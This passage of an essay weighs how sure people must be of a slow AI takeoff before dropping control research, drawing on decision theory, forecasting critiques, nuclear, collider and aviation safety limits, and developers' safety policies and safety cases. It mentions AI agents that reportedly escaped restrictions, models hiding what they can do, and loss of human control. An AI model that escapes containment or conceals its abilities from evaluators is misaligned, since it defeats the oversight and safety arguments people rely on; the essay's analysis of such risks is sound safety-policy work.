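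A 1 per cent chance of fast takeoff is a hundred times Buffon's cutoff, and a 10 per cent chance is a thousand times. But one could instead apply the cutoff to the chance that the work prevents a catastrophe, which is the probability of a fast takeoff multiplied by how much the work reduces the risk. The table shows how probable a fast takeoff must be for that chance to reach each cutoff.

| Cutoff | Work that cuts the risk in a fast takeoff by 2 percentage points | Work that cuts it by a hundredth of a point |
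|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 100% |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 0.03% | 7% |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | practically zero | practically zero |

Buffon's cutoff would rule out the less effective work even if a fast takeoff were almost certain. But using it this way is a mistake, because whether a risk falls below the cutoff can depend on the period over which it is measured. In Buffon's own example, a man has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day. His chance of dying within a year is 3.6 per cent, and sensible people do prepare for that. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) makes this a general objection to ignoring improbable outcomes. Similarly, a research programme could exceed the cutoff as a whole even if every grant within it fell below it.

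The philosopher Petra Kosonen therefore considers what people can achieve together. According to a forum summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Buffon would ignore a chance that small, even though at $10 million a life the reduction is worth at least $34 billion to Americans alone, or 34 times the spending. Her estimate is a judgement, but anyone who doubts it should argue that the money would achieve less, which they can do without setting a cutoff below which probabilities are ignored.

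Rejecting cutoffs also has a drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. He then offers a hundred years, again with 99.9 per cent of the previous chance, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

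Beckstead and Thomas call people reckless if they approve of every swap, and so prefer the last ticket to the first, and timid if they object to one of the swaps however large the prize. The only other option is to accept that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first.

People who use a cutoff are timid, and this leads to odd choices. A timid person might prefer a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number. Suppose the 10 per cent chance depends on a raffle, and the rescue plan is changed so that, if the ticket wins, it saves ten times as many people in 99 cases out of 100 and one fewer person in the remaining case. That is surely an improvement. But after a thousand such changes, the plan saves an enormous number of people in the 99 cases and nobody in the other, which gives the 9.9 per cent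 chance that the timid person rejected. Reckless people have a different problem, because they must prefer the slightest chance of an infinite reward to any finite good they could have for certain.

Beckstead and Thomas also describe a better kind of cutoff, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties. Cibinel (2023) argues that under any precise version of it, either tiny chances of huge prizes still determine some choices, or a person's preferences become circular.

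We can decide what to do about a 1 per cent risk without solving this paradox. The chance that the devil's ticket works falls to 1 per cent at about the 4,600th swap, before it reaches Buffon's cutoff at about the 9,200th or Monton's at about the 35,200th.

### Numbers nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgement, and that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

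Induction requires similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

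Deduction requires a reliable model of the world. They think this works for only one extinction risk, asteroids, with some help from induction. Researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones nobody has seen, because the system is purely physical. The future of AI depends on technology and politics, for which no such model exists.

That leaves judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a months-long tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, at least a hundred times what the lowest quarter of superforecasters said. Participants tried to persuade each other throughout, but few changed their minds.

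A good track record wouldn't show whose estimate of a small risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Showing reliably that the first is better would take something like a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

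Their target is the probability of extinction, and there is somewhat better evidence about takeoff speed. AI Impacts' history of technological jumps provides an imperfect set of past cases, and the feedback model gives researchers a quantity, r, to measure. But the break-even formula also requires an estimate of how much a piece of work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and for that people have only judgement. One reader of the essay pointed out that the risk without any precautions is hard even to define, because AI companies try to make their systems do what customers want as an ordinary part of making a product. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate the danger from an asteroid that nobody tries to deflect.

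If the published modelling overstates the probability of a fast takeoff by a factor of ten, the range of 10 to 40 per cent falls to 1 to 4 per cent. That would still justify the small research programme, which needs a probability of at least 0.5 per cent, but would no longer justify the programme that costs twenty times as much.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they can reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not one. They don't recommend doing nothing, though, and they don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts. A foundation could therefore fund control research based on its own estimate without violating their principle.

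They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In the comments on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The same question applies to anyone who wants to cancel research on the control problem because they believe takeoff will be slow. Their claim to be 99.5 per cent sure is also a probability estimate, and it has no better track record than estimates of extinction risk.

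### Choosing without a probability

Some decision rules let a person use the range of probabilities they can't rule out, instead of a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists these imprecise probabilities as one of four major challenges to the standard theory of maximising expected value.

Suppose someone can say only that the probability of a fast takeoff is between 0.1 and 20 per cent. A cautious rule is to judge each option by its expected result at the worst plausible estimate, here 20 per cent. A milder rule is to give weight to both ends of the range. With equal weights, the person acts as if the probability were about 10 per cent. A third rule is to adopt a measure only if it is worthwhile at both ends. The table applies each rule to the four invented measures from the earlier calculations.

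| Measure | Break-even probability | Worst plausible estimate | Equal weight on both ends | Worth its cost at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research programme | 0.5% | fund | fund | drop |
| The same programme at twenty times the cost | 10% | fund | only just fund | drop |
| Small programme that also helps a little in a slow takeoff | below zero | fund | fund | fund |
| Costly slowdown of AI development | 22% | reject | reject | reject |

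Another well-known rule is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Here it gives the same answer as equal weighting, which is to fund the small programme. Cancelling the programme if the true probability of fast takeoff is 20 per cent would lose nearly fifty times as much as funding it would waste if the true probability is 0.1 per cent.

Using the worst plausible estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, instead of the best guess, raises the required confidence in a slow one. Informed people disagree about this chance by a factor of about ten, so suppose the worst plausible estimate is ten times the best guess. Someone would then need to be 99.95 per cent sure of a slow takeoff to drop the small programme, instead of 99.5. For the programme that costs twenty times as much, the required confidence rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and for the slowdown from 78 to about 98.

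A serious weakness of this rule is that its results depend entirely on where the range ends, and people have least evidence about that. Somebody who refuses to rule out a 90 per cent chance of fast takeoff would have to support every measure in the table. A critic could also use the rule to argue against a slowdown, by insisting on the worst plausible estimate of the harm it might do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is close to the third rule. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In the table, only the programme that also helps in a slow takeoff qualifies. Englander accepted this standard but thought a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Without that requirement, a government could meet the standard with measures that would achieve very little in a fast takeoff.

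### What caution costs

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, without becoming a separate species. They argue that if this is right, drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. AI would do the kind of harm that earlier technologies have done, such as increasing inequality, and the measures could add to it. For instance, a rule that allowed only a few licensed companies to build powerful systems would give those companies great power and make everybody else depend on their security.

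The earlier figures for a costly slowdown are based on the assumption that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point even in a slow takeoff. If it instead increased the risk by one point, the break-even probability of a fast takeoff would rise from 22 to 36 per cent, so confidence above 64 per cent in a slow takeoff would be enough to reject the slowdown.

A fast takeoff would also concentrate power, because a small lead grows when progress speeds up. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that the first company to set off recursive self-improvement could be many years' worth of progress ahead. Anyone who opposes a slowdown because it would favour a few companies should therefore also consider the power that a fast takeoff would give a single company.

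Even if delay does no harm to competition, people will die during it whom superintelligence might have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, launching it raises the average life expectancy of people now alive unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 97 per cent. The threshold is so high because someone with 40 years left could expect 1,400 if all went well, so any gamble with more than a 3 per cent chance of success would raise their life expectancy.

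But that model compares launching superintelligence with never having it, and a short delay gives up much less than never launching. Suppose about 0.75 per cent of people die each year and the risk of catastrophe is now 30 per cent. Waiting a year then gives more people the long life if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. So a person could prefer a 97 per cent risk to never having superintelligence and still think it foolish to launch this year.

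Bostrom's fuller models account for progress in safety and for how much people prefer benefits sooner. He finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a kind of deferral, because the pause comes only once researchers have systems to study. It relies on people being able to stop at the right moment. In a takeoff of a few months, they would have to notice that moment, agree on it and halt within weeks, which they are more likely to manage if they have prepared.

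The result depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and he warns in the posted version of the paper that a full answer would have to include other factors. A critic complained that the 97 per cent figure amounts to letting nearly everyone die so that a few can live much longer. Bostrom replied that the simple model isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and that his later models account for how benefits are distributed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

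None of this counts against control research that doesn't delay the launch. If such research shortens the final pause, people who want the benefits soon should want it done early.

### Measures that both camps accept

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that policy should mainly aim to reduce uncertainty about where AI is heading and to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Both would be useful if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and better information would also help people notice a takeoff early. Resilience is less help against a permanent loss of control, because there may be no chance to recover, although stronger computer security would make it harder for an AI to gain control.

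The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, attributes most of the disagreement to recursive self-improvement. The group expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about AI before the loop starts, but a policy based entirely on experience with ordinary technology could fail suddenly once it does.

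In November 2025, people from both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed about how fast AI would transform the world, but they agreed that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, that AI should not run critical systems on its own, and that developers should be open about their work and submit to independent audits. They also wanted governments to get better at tracking AI and to prevent companies from running self-improvement loops without outside monitoring.

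Both sides also thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, so both can support these measures without giving up much of what they want from AI. Audits and monitoring cost far less than halting development, and they would help against ordinary accidents and fraud even if takeoff never came. Someone certain of a slow takeoff would therefore still have good reason to start on them now.

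## What standards of proof are used elsewhere and by AI developers?

Physicists, engineers and regulators deciding whether to run a small risk of an irreversible disaster have often wanted to be far more than 99 per cent sure that it wouldn't happen. But they had kinds of evidence that nobody has about takeoff, and most of them were deciding whether to go ahead with something dangerous, not whether to cancel research on the danger.

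### Igniting the atmosphere

While physicists were planning the first atomic bombs, Edward Teller worried that one might ignite the air. A hot enough explosion would make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release more heat. If fusion heated the air faster than radiation cooled it, the reaction would spread. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took this concern to colleagues including Hans Bethe, head of the project's theoretical division. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, Bethe said Emil Konopinski had helped to show that ignition was "incredibly impossible", which settled the matter.

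The physicists compared how fast the air would gain and lose energy at every temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, and that all this energy stayed where it was produced. Even under these assumptions, the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. Losses came closest to gains at more than 100 billion degrees, where they were still about 1.6 times as large, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

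In 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, three Manhattan Project scientists wrote up their analysis of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary, in which they concluded that no self-sustaining chain of reactions was "likely to be started". They ended by calling for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, in effect allowing for the possibility that the argument itself was wrong.

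Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported after interviewing him that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account in 1976, saying that ignition of the atmosphere was simply impossible and not a matter of probabilities, so three in a million may never have been a limit that anyone used.

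Several of the physicists thought from the start that the danger was far-fetched, but they did the calculation anyway. It took a few people a little time, and they would have been foolish to skip it merely because ignition was improbable. It is therefore a good precedent for a small programme of control research, but not for a slowdown that would require large sacrifices.

People can make mistakes even when the physics is well understood. In 1954, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released the energy of fifteen million tons because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

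### Particle colliders

Some people feared that particle colliders might create a tiny black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva had evidence as well as theory, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. In 2008, they calculated that these collisions already amounted to about 100,000 of the collider's research programmes.

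This argument had a gap, because whatever a cosmic ray creates moves at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet, while a collider could create something slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

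Reviewers of an earlier American collider were less careful about what counts as a small risk. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues used astronomical evidence to argue that the chance of a strangelet disaster was below one in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent replied in 2004 that, with six billion people alive, this bound still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and that the most cautious bound in another review allowed for 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. Kent argued that these bounds weren't reassuring enough by themselves, even if physicists had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was much lower.

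### Reactors and aircraft

Nobody can show that a reactor or an aircraft will never fail, so regulators set numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aviation regulators require any single failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of less than about one in a billion per hour of flight.

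Regulators based the aviation limit on past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per ten million hours from all such faults combined. They then assumed that each aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic faults and divided the allowance equally among them.

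A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can check this limit by test-flying one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If three independent parts each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. The calculation does not hold if one fault can disable all three parts, or if the design lacks the backups it assumes. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after an automatic system acted on false readings from a single sensor.

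Past failures also show when calculations are too optimistic. Five large power reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is a rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American limit, although American regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design.

### What these limits would require of takeoff

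We can convert these limits into the required confidence in a slow takeoff by assuming, as before, that a fast takeoff has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone and a slow takeoff has none.

| Limit | Tolerated chance of disaster | Confidence in slow takeoff needed to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage in one reactor in one year | 1 in 10,000 | 99.97% |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | 99.999% |
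| Dar's bound for a collider | 1 in 50 million | 99.99999% |

Even the loosest of these standards is stricter than the 99.5 per cent confidence needed to cancel the small research programme, and it applies to an accident that may kill nobody. They are limits for going ahead with a hazard, so they would apply to a developer who wanted to build superintelligence and whose only protection was the hope that takeoff would be slow. Someone could reasonably argue for a looser limit on AI than on a collider, since AI might save many lives, but it would have to be a thousand times looser than Compton's before 99 per cent confidence was enough.

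For AI takeoff, we lack most of the evidence that makes these limits attainable elsewhere. The physicists who studied ignition could assume the worst about nitrogen and still show that the air was safe. Assuming the worst about r, the strength of the feedback in AI research, doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because the highest published estimates are far above one, which implies a fast takeoff. There are also no natural examples of AI takeoff for astronomers to observe. Regulators could learn from aircraft accidents because each killed at most a few hundred people and everyone else could improve the design, but an AI takeoff that went wrong might not leave people able to do the same.

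AI developers have a growing record of failures in their existing systems. But those systems are weaker than the ones a takeoff would produce, so the record is better evidence about the next model than about a whole takeoff.

### What to assume without such evidence

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky dealt with the lack of evidence by assuming, as a default, that an AI's intelligence might jump by any amount. He gave three reasons for this. He called the assumption conservative, said it discourages people from building AI they don't understand, and thought large jumps probable. Somebody who thinks large jumps unlikely could still accept the first two reasons.

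Assuming a large jump isn't always conservative, however. An emergency halt that governments could keep up for only six months might be enough if takeoff lasted a few weeks, but not if AI stayed near human level for five years. Where it was safer to assume slow improvement, Yudkowsky wanted plans that would still work if an AI stayed near human level for years, so a plan that meets his standard has to work at either speed.

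Anthropic has adopted a default assumption about how hard AI will be to control, though not about how quickly it will advance. In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), the company described three kinds of scenario: optimistic ones, in which existing methods are nearly good enough; intermediate ones, in which safety takes a great deal of work; and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can make very powerful AI safe. It warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and said people should therefore act as if they might be in one unless they have sufficient evidence that they aren't. It didn't specify how much evidence would be sufficient.

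The company's chief executive has since described a weaker test for stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A company can follow both this rule and the 2023 rule, which requires evidence before it can relax, by continuing to build AI while preparing for the worst. But because the 2026 rule requires evidence before stopping, the company will keep building while the evidence remains unclear.

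### DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind states its assumptions more explicitly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see nothing that would stop AI at human level, and find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. Based on economic growth models, they also find it plausible that AI research done by AI will start a runaway feedback loop. However, they rely on the assumption of "approximate continuity", that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually.

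Takeoff could still be fast under this assumption, because Shah and colleagues put no limit on how quickly those inputs might grow. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, software improved a million-fold in eight months through twenty doublings. Each doubling was a modest step, so progress was continuous even though takeoff was fast.

If AI progress is continuous, developers can test their methods on each generation of AI and correct mistaken assumptions as they appear, and they don't have to prepare for arbitrarily powerful systems yet. Shah and colleagues plan for the abilities that might plausibly emerge over the next several increases in scale, and leave new risks from superintelligence for future work. This limited deferral depends on the steps between generations being small, even if they come quickly.

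Shah and colleagues say that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human labour, there would very probably be a major problem that nobody had foreseen. They think AI progress so far doesn't look like that. In its history of technology, AI Impacts found no large jump in either of the AI trends it examined, which gives them some support, but two trends are a very small sample. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls similar assumptions by OpenAI "far too strong". He thinks several sudden changes have already happened and expects more.

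Continuity also doesn't guarantee enough time for testing. In the example with r at 1.2, the first doubling takes a month but the twentieth takes about three and a half days. A developer who needed two weeks to test each doubling would fall behind after the seventh. Shah and colleagues accept that a feedback loop would leave very little time to react. They prefer safety methods that developers could apply at short notice, and expect AI to take over more of the safety work. Using AI this way might speed up testing if people could trust the AI doing it.

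OpenAI also relies on learning as it goes. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company doesn't assume theory alone can predict every future alignment problem, so it must test systems in the real world. Hanson would agree that theory has limits, but this approach works only if each mistake is small enough to survive.

### When does automated research trigger a response?

Many developers publish policies that link dangerous abilities to precautions. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* warns that such AI could create new challenges for human control. The table summarises the thresholds the three companies published in 2025.

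| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI is a superhuman researcher, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely | AI brings about two years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year |
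| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

All three companies required stronger protection against theft of a model that crossed a threshold. At its lower threshold, Anthropic also required itself to make a case that it had dealt with the main risks of misalignment. DeepMind required a safety case before using such a model on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI committed to halting further development at its upper threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards.

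These rules have been changing. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting it by August. Reaching a "Critical" level doesn't necessarily stop a release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced the first model to reach that level, for cybersecurity but not for research, and released it with stronger safeguards.

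None of these thresholds requires a company to show that takeoff will be slow. They require it to respond once AI research has sped up, or once AI can do enough of the work to speed it up, and the response could come late. Three months at five times the normal pace is 15 months' worth of progress. If takeoff needs only three years' worth of progress at the normal pace, more than 40 per cent of it would already be over. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman researcher, might give an earlier warning. Anthropic's threshold might too, because progress only has to double in speed and the company could act on a projection. Both would depend on reliable measurements, and the companies' current figures on how much research AI does are a poor guide to how much faster research has become.

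### A speed limit instead of a forecast

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that governments limit the speed of the feedback loop in which AI models help build their successors. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

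Such a rule would allow at most four to six generations of AI a year, even if training took no time. If each generation doubled the quality of the software, the waits alone would make the twenty doublings in the example take 3.3 to 4.9 years instead of eight months. But if each generation were ten times as good as the last, a million-fold improvement would take only six generations, and the waits would total 12 to 18 months. So the rule could guarantee a slow takeoff only if something also limited the size of each step. Amodei proposes that companies meet safety standards before they train or deploy more capable systems, which could limit the steps if the standards were close enough together.

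Anthropic has adopted an experimental waiting period and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think the proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

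### How sure can a safety case be?

Developers are also starting to adopt the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the method comes from safety-critical industries. Those industries have standards, such as those for aircraft software and car electronics, that link the level of risk to the amount of checking required. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

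*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much confidence a safety case can support. Its example is an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough to help attackers. Using a method called Assurance 2.0, an assessor breaks the main claim into smaller ones, looks for "defeaters" (reasons to doubt any part of the argument), estimates how likely each remaining part is to be true, and combines the estimates.

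They applied this to a fragment of the case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in every part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A complete argument would have many more parts, and with fifty, each would have to be about 99.9 per cent certain. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be very hard to reach, particularly for claims about the future.

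A developer can be more confident in a conclusion by supporting it with more than one argument. If two seven-part arguments were independent and either was enough to establish the conclusion, about 96.5 per cent confidence in each part would give 95 per cent overall. But the arguments may not be independent. One may rest on a model's lack of ability and the other on the company's power to control it, and both would fail if the model had hidden what it could do.

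A developer can also claim only that the chance of serious harm from a system is below some stated figure. It will be more confident of this than that the system poses no risk at all. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict a sunny day and, separately, know that such predictions are right 19 times out of 20. Forecasters learn this by checking thousands of predictions against the weather. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes, so their estimates depend on judgement.

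To make those judgements easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts, whose reasoning other people can inspect. However, models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, which repeating the exercise wouldn't reveal. Barrett and colleagues also want outside challengers to look for flaws in the developer's argument.

### What OpenAI proposed

On 28 September 2026, after its agents had escaped their restrictions for a second time, OpenAI proposed applying this kind of argument to training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities bring complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation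 or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines cover training against misbehaviour, containment and monitoring. They recommend tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, keeping records that agents can't alter, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor raises a serious alarm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how the company or its customers use the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

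OpenAI's documentation describes precautions, but the company has not published how confident it would need to be before continuing a run. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it would require 95 per cent confidence or 99.9 per cent. Publishing a figure might only give a false impression of precision, because confidence is hard to estimate, but people would know what the company considered acceptable.

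At the end of November, OpenAI went further and called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say in *People must remain in control of the future* are needed to keep people in control. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A dangerous ability could appear suddenly even while perplexity improved steadily, so the other tests OpenAI wants alongside it would matter a great deal.

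### Who has to prove what

An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers. OpenAI and Amodei now accept a version of this rule for AI developers. In September, OpenAI also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

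These proposals ask developers for evidence that the next model is safe. That is easier to provide than proof that takeoff will be slow, which nobody could give to the standard of a collider review. But a developer can know that the next model is safe only if it won't be much more capable than expected. If it could suddenly become far more capable than the systems on which the developer tested its safeguards, those tests would provide very little evidence of safety. So a developer who relies on checking one model at a time should also have to show that the next increase in capability will be small.

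For people deciding whether to fund research, a burden of proof can mislead in either direction. Thorstad would give fast takeoff little credence until its defenders produced strong evidence, while Yudkowsky would plan for it until somebody ruled it out. The break-even formula already takes account of how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Suppose somebody's best estimate of the chance of fast takeoff is 5 per cent. That estimate supports the small research programme, which breaks even at 0.5 per cent, but not the costly slowdown, which breaks even at 22 per cent. If they entered 25 per cent to be conservative, they would count the stakes twice and support the slowdown. If they entered 0.1 per cent because nobody had proved that takeoff would be fast, they would cancel the research programme.
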